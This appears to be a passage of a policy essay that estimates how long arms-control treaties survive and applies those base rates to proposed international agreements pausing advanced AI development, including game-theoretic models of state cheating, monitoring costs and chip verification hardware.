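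Defining a class by subject is better, but the problem remains if the person choosing the class already knows how the treaties turned out. "US–Russian treaties limiting deployed weapons" and "restraint treaties open to most of the world's states" are both reasonable classes. Every treaty in the first has ended. Of the six treaties, the second includes the Antarctic Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, none of which has ended.

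No treaty in this last group has ended, so the estimated hazard is zero divided by 155, and the median can't be calculated because that would require dividing by zero. We can say only, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard is below about 1.9 percent a year and the median above 36 years. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice*, a guide to testing the reliability of equipment, describes the same problem with machines that never broke down during a trial. It recommends Bayesian methods, which combine the data with an estimate made beforehand.

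A simple version adds some imaginary experience to the real record. With one imaginary ending in 50 treaty-years, the hazard for the three surviving treaties becomes 1/205 per year, and the median lifespan is 142 years. With two imaginary endings in 40 treaty-years, the hazard becomes 2/195 and the median is 68 years. The method always gives an answer, but here the answer depends mostly on the imaginary experience. That experience is usually based on another reference class, so choosing it means deciding again which treaties are comparable.

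### Endings that share a cause

All of these formulas assume that treaties end independently of one another, but the five endings in the catalogue's table were related. Each was either a withdrawal by the United States or Russia or the expiry of a treaty between them, and four of the five came between 2019 and 2026, while relations between the two countries were deteriorating.

Linked endings carry less information than independent ones. If one broken relationship explains most of the five endings, the catalogue's table is closer to a record of one failure than of five, and its true interval is much wider than 42 to 300 years. A decade of bad relations between two other powers could end several treaties at once, or a century could pass without such a decade.

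Survival may have common causes too. Thirteen treaties in the table have not ended, and all but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 date from after the Second World War, so their survival is weak evidence of whether such treaties could survive another war on that scale.

### Treaties that never took effect

The calculations measure each treaty's lifespan from its entry into force, so they leave out SALT II, START II and every other attempt that failed before that point. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, but their negotiators never produced a treaty.

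The ban on all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, is a larger example. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and the Congressional Research Service counted 35 in 2025. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. It adds no treaty-years and no ending to the table. Yet according to the same catalogue, every American president since then has said the United States would continue its own moratorium on testing, which began in 1992. Formal dates therefore miss some restraint as well as some failures.

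These omissions matter little to a government that already has a treaty in force, but they matter to one deciding whether to begin negotiations. That government has to discount the expected benefit of a treaty by the chance that negotiations will fail, and it cannot estimate that chance from a list of concluded treaties.

### Whether old treaties are safer

The constant-hazard figures are based on the assumption that a treaty is as likely to end in its fiftieth year as in its fifth. Clark and colleagues give medical examples of other patterns. The risk of death falls over time for people recovering from surgery, rises for those with leukaemia, and rises and then falls for those with tuberculosis. Treaties could follow any of these patterns. The risk of ending may fall as governments get used to a restraint and build institutions around it, or rise as technology and the balance of power gradually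 change from what they were when the governments signed.

Of the six treaties, one ended in the 113 treaty-years before age twenty (0.9 percent a year), two ended in the 79 treaty-years between twenty and forty (2.5 percent a year), and none ended in the 37 treaty-years after that. This is only weak evidence that a treaty which reaches forty is safe. If the chance of ending were 1.3 percent a year at every age, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of no endings in those last 37 treaty-years.

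A Weibull model, which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily with age, fits the six best with a rising hazard and a median of 50 years. Its shape parameter is about 1.5, where 1 would mean a constant hazard, but a standard test cannot distinguish the two with so little data. None of the eighteen treaties ended after age 31 either. Together they have spent 169 treaty-years beyond age 40, and if the hazard were constant, there would be about a 30 percent chance of seeing no endings in that time.

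Even good evidence that the hazard falls with age would not show that individual treaties become safer. Suppose half of all new treaties have a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the other half have a 1 percent chance, and these chances never change. The average hazard in the first year is 5.5 percent. After twenty years, about 12 percent of the high-risk treaties and 82 percent of the low-risk ones are left, so the average hazard among the survivors falls to about 2.2 percent. No treaty has become safer, and a new treaty of unknown type would still start at 5.5 percent. The Antarctic Treaty's survival into its seventh decade is therefore weak evidence about how safe a new treaty would be early on.

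## How far the base rates apply to agreements on AI

An AI coordination regime is an agreement among states to limit the development or deployment of advanced AI, together with the institutions set up under it. No such regime has a track record, so an estimate of how long one would last has to start from treaties on other subjects. Whether that estimate is encouraging depends on how long the regime needs to last, and the main proposals differ widely on this.

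### Five years, eleven years or decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the longest halt. Its leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The draft treaty that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book is an early version of MIRI's plan. It has unlimited duration and lets states withdraw on twelve months' notice. *Article XV* requires a departing state to give up its AI chips and help the treaty's agency certify that it can no longer train or run dangerous systems.

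Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a later version of MIRI's plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard it is to make such a system reliably do what people want.

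Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pauses in AI development, summarizes the plan's timetable. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The agreement would therefore have to last eleven years, with the pause taking up the last five.

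Finke proposes the shortest agreement, a five-year cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. During that time a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice.

Finke chose four months' notice because he worries mainly about countries outside the agreement. If one of them bought enough chips to match the members, it would still have to build a data centre for them, and the fastest builders have finished one in about four months. A member that gave notice at once could be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. MIRI's twelve months' notice is meant instead to protect against the departing state. Under Finke's terms that state keeps its chips, so the remaining members would have only four months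 before it could train whatever it liked.

### The chance of surviving that long

The six main treaties ended at a rate of 1.3 percent a year, and the six treaties limiting American and Russian weapons ended at 5.8 percent a year. If an AI agreement faced the higher rate every year, its chance of lasting eleven years would be e^(−0.058 × 11), or 53 percent. The table also gives 95 percent intervals and the number of treaties that lasted that long. All the figures are original calculations.

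| Years in force | Chance at 1.3% a year | Main treaties that lasted | Chance at 5.8% a year | US–Russian treaties that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% (83–99) | 6 of 6 | 75% (53–90) | 6 of 6 |
| 11 | 87% (66–97) | 6 of 6 | 53% (25–79) | 4 of 6 |
| 30 | 68% (32–92) | 4 of 6 | 18% (2–53) | 1 of 6 |

The formula fits the record closely at thirty years, but it seems to underestimate treaty survival over short periods. No treaty in either group ended before its fifth anniversary, and SALT I ended on that date only because negotiators had given it a five-year term. Governments seldom sign agreements they expect to leave within a few years.

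If we count only state withdrawals as endings, the hazard is 1.9 percent, and the chance that Finke's agreement lasts its full five years rises from 75 to 91 percent.

Plan A is more exposed because it has to last six years before its pause begins. If the risk of ending is 5.8 percent a year, the agreement has a 29 percent chance of ending before 2035. If it lasts until then, it has a 75 percent chance of lasting until 2040.

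Like the hazard rates they are based on, these figures leave out failed negotiations and measure how long treaties formally remain in force, so an AI treaty with a secret violator would count as surviving. If MIRI is right about the danger, that error would be much worse for AI than for germ weapons, because a single hidden project could defeat the treaty's purpose.

### AI and the six treaties compared

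The figures also assume that an AI agreement would resemble the treaties used to estimate the two hazards. The table compares such an agreement with those treaties on six features that seem to have affected how long restraint lasted. The entries are rough judgments.

| Agreement | Value of what states forgo | Substitutes | Visibility of a breach | Capable states | Private firms | Technical change |
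|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | High, but very costly to build | Cruisers, aircraft carriers | High | Five | Built ships to government order | Slow for battleships, fast for aircraft |
| Antarctic Treaty | Low so far | Oil and minerals elsewhere | High on land, low at sea | About a dozen at first | Minor | Slow |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Low for the US, high for Soviet leaders | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Very low | Many | Use similar equipment for medicines | Fast |
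| ABM Treaty | Low at first, higher by 2001 | More offensive missiles | High | Two | Worked under government contract | Slow, then faster |
| Montreal Protocol | Moderate | Good ones within a few years | Fairly high, from air samples | A few large producers, more later | Made and sold the product | Fast, and it helped |
| INF Treaty | Moderate | Missiles on ships and aircraft | High at listed sites, low elsewhere | Two, then China as well | Worked under government contract | Slow |
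| A limit on AI | Possibly very high | Existing and specialized AI | High for large data centres, low for research | Two leaders, others some years behind | Lead the field | Very fast |

AI combines difficulties that mostly arose separately under earlier treaties. Like CFCs, it is a commercial product with many civilian uses. Like germ weapons, it depends on research that outsiders can't easily see. Like missile defence, it may become much more attractive while the treaty is in force. Under MIRI's plan, companies could keep selling existing AI systems and developing specialized ones, such as those for self-driving cars, but these would not replace the military and economic advantages that states hope to gain from more general systems.

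Large-scale training is the easiest part to see, because it takes thousands of specialized chips from a small number of suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose tracking the chips and banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. Monitors can measure electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside a data centre, but they would probably have to go inside to be sure that a company was running an old model rather than training a new one. Private ownership need not prevent such inspections, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

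Better software is much harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Their agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. At that rate, the computation needed would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run too small to need approval could then produce a model as capable as the best one the agreement had allowed at the start.

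They would therefore also restrict research and check compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because it employed a similar number of people, yet its scale stayed hidden until a few insiders defected.

The number of capable states looks more favourable, at least at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A deal between the two could therefore be useful for a while, but other countries would be free to ignore it, as China was with the INF Treaty.

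Some researchers think comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the critics' main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private organizations play a large part in developing it, experts disagree about its risks, and it advances quickly and unpredictably.

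Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because history supplies concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious plans that governments once took seriously. One was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international organization control of all dangerous nuclear work. One work in her review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might object to an AI pause that froze an American lead for the same reason, or accept it at first and come to resent it, as Japan's naval officers resented the Washington ratios.

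This defence works for concepts and warnings but not for hazard rates. A warning can be useful because two cases differ, but a hazard rate applies to a new treaty only if that treaty resembles the old ones in whatever made them end. The critics' objections therefore apply most strongly to the 5.8 percent figure, which comes entirely from treaties between Washington and Moscow on missiles, missile defences and warheads. The 1.3 percent figure covers a wider range of subjects, including a commercial one, but it comes from six famous treaties picked for contrast.

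### A pause that becomes harder to keep

Gan's model gives a reason to expect an AI pause to be much less durable than either hazard implies. It has two countries, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI for 36 months but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The gap between their systems stays the same, but the later a secret programme began, the faster it could close that gap. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

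The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own work. If monitors find secret programmes at a rate of m per month, the chance that they miss one for w months is e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If both race, each gets 1.0, and so does a cheat once the other side responds. Cheating does not pay as long as

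2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. When w is twelve months, it is enough for monitors to have a 32 percent chance of finding the programme in time. But m has to double whenever w halves, and monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this 18.9 months into the pause, after which policing the pause costs more than it is worth to either country.

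Changing the inputs moves that date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
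| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never supportable |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds for almost its whole length, because a party that starts cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart. With equal computing power, a follower six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause.

Gan calls these dates conditional on the inputs, "not estimated treaty lifetimes", and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model's definition of success is also doubtful. A country counts as having lost once its rival passes the level at which that country paused. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.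 If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than the dates. During the battleship holiday, British shipyards lost orders and skilled workers, so Britain became less able to break out of the agreement. An AI pause that lets companies keep building data centres would make breaking out easier over time. The risk of the pause ending would therefore rise from month to month, which a constant rate taken from old treaties would not reflect.

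A treaty could slow the effect by limiting computing power as well. MIRI's plan partly does this by banning the design of better AI chips, but it allows companies to keep making existing ones. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production or destroying existing chips, which would give other states more time to respond to a violation. They decided that the extra time did not clearly justify either step, because they think it is feasible to track chips and check how their owners use them.

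### Fear of racing and fast detection

A state might also keep to an agreement, even if nobody monitors it, because it fears what a race would lead to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth nothing if the winner takes everything, and both states lose C if either loses control of superintelligence. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

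If the two states are evenly matched and fairly sure of what it would take to build superintelligence, the preprint's formulas give two thresholds for C. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing if C is below about 1.6 and by pausing if C is above about 8.9. Between these values, each wants to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

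Someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction would put C far above 8.9. But governments would also have to believe that the risk is 15 percent. If the risk were 5 percent, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, even though a safer racer also gains less speed in the model. This affects how long a pause lasts, because a pause is meant to make AI development safer, and racing becomes more tempting if safety research succeeds.

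The model covers a single decision, so it can show when a state would want to pause but not for how long. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, pausing would remain rational only until the gains from further safety work fell below the gains from getting ahead. An agreement that ended at that point might have served its purpose, but two governments could easily disagree about when they had reached that point.

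Having a clear leader doesn't solve the problem either. If one state had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would pause as long as the other did, but the weaker state would join only if C were above about 3.7. Otherwise it would use the leader's pause to try to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues argue in a preprint that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Most of this required little of governments, so it is weak evidence that any of them would give up the technology. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates.

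Fear of a race can also weaken an agreement. In one of Gan's variations, a race would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let a cheating follower get ahead than race against it. Detection would therefore not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

Engineers have proposed fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove to other governments how the chip's owner had used it, or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on this hardware, argue that it could make agreements stable because fast detection reduces what a state gains from cheating first. They assume that each side values winning the AI race about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and that the first to cheat has at most a 75 percent chance of winning. On those assumptions, they find that a risk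 of catastrophe of about 10 percent could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

A simple calculation shows why. If staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning by cheating is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth zero, then cheating with a 75 percent chance of winning is worth 1.125, as long as no catastrophe happens. An 11 percent chance of catastrophe cancels the gain. If the other side discovered the breach at once and responded in full, the cheat's chance of winning might fall to 50 percent. Cheating would then be worth only 0.75, even with no risk of catastrophe.

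For this reason Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported violations than if they blocked them. With blocking, a state that had secretly learned to disable the lock could get ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. They see an exception if a few hours of forbidden computing could bring a decisive advantage, since reporting would then come too late and only blocking would help. They considered this implausible in April 2025.

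Rival governments would also need to trust the hardware's design, and the factories that made it would need inspectors. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, which would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Governments would also have to find and manage the powerful chips already in use, which lack the device.

Detecting a breach helps only if the other parties respond, which the United States was slow to do under the INF Treaty. If they do respond, better detection may shorten a treaty's formal life. The lack of inspections probably helped the Biological Weapons Convention survive. An AI agreement whose members could detect a breach within days might collapse within weeks of the breach, but until then it would have restrained them far better than the convention restrained the Soviet Union.

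### Promises in place in 2026

Governments and companies have so far relied mostly on voluntary promises about advanced AI. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build.

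Talks of this kind have had very different results. The Vienna Convention's promises of research and cooperation led to the Montreal Protocol within two and a half years, but four decades of voluntary declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have not led to inspections. Scher and colleagues hope for the first pattern and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

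Company pledges have a short history. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, after about two years and five months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

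Anthropic's pledge is weak evidence about treaties, because the company could rewrite its policy without giving notice or releasing a partner from a matching promise. But its new condition reflects the same fear of outsiders that led Finke to include a withdrawal clause. Finke also notes that in January 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A treaty, unlike a company's own policy, could also bind their competitors, but only if the governments of all the serious competitors joined.
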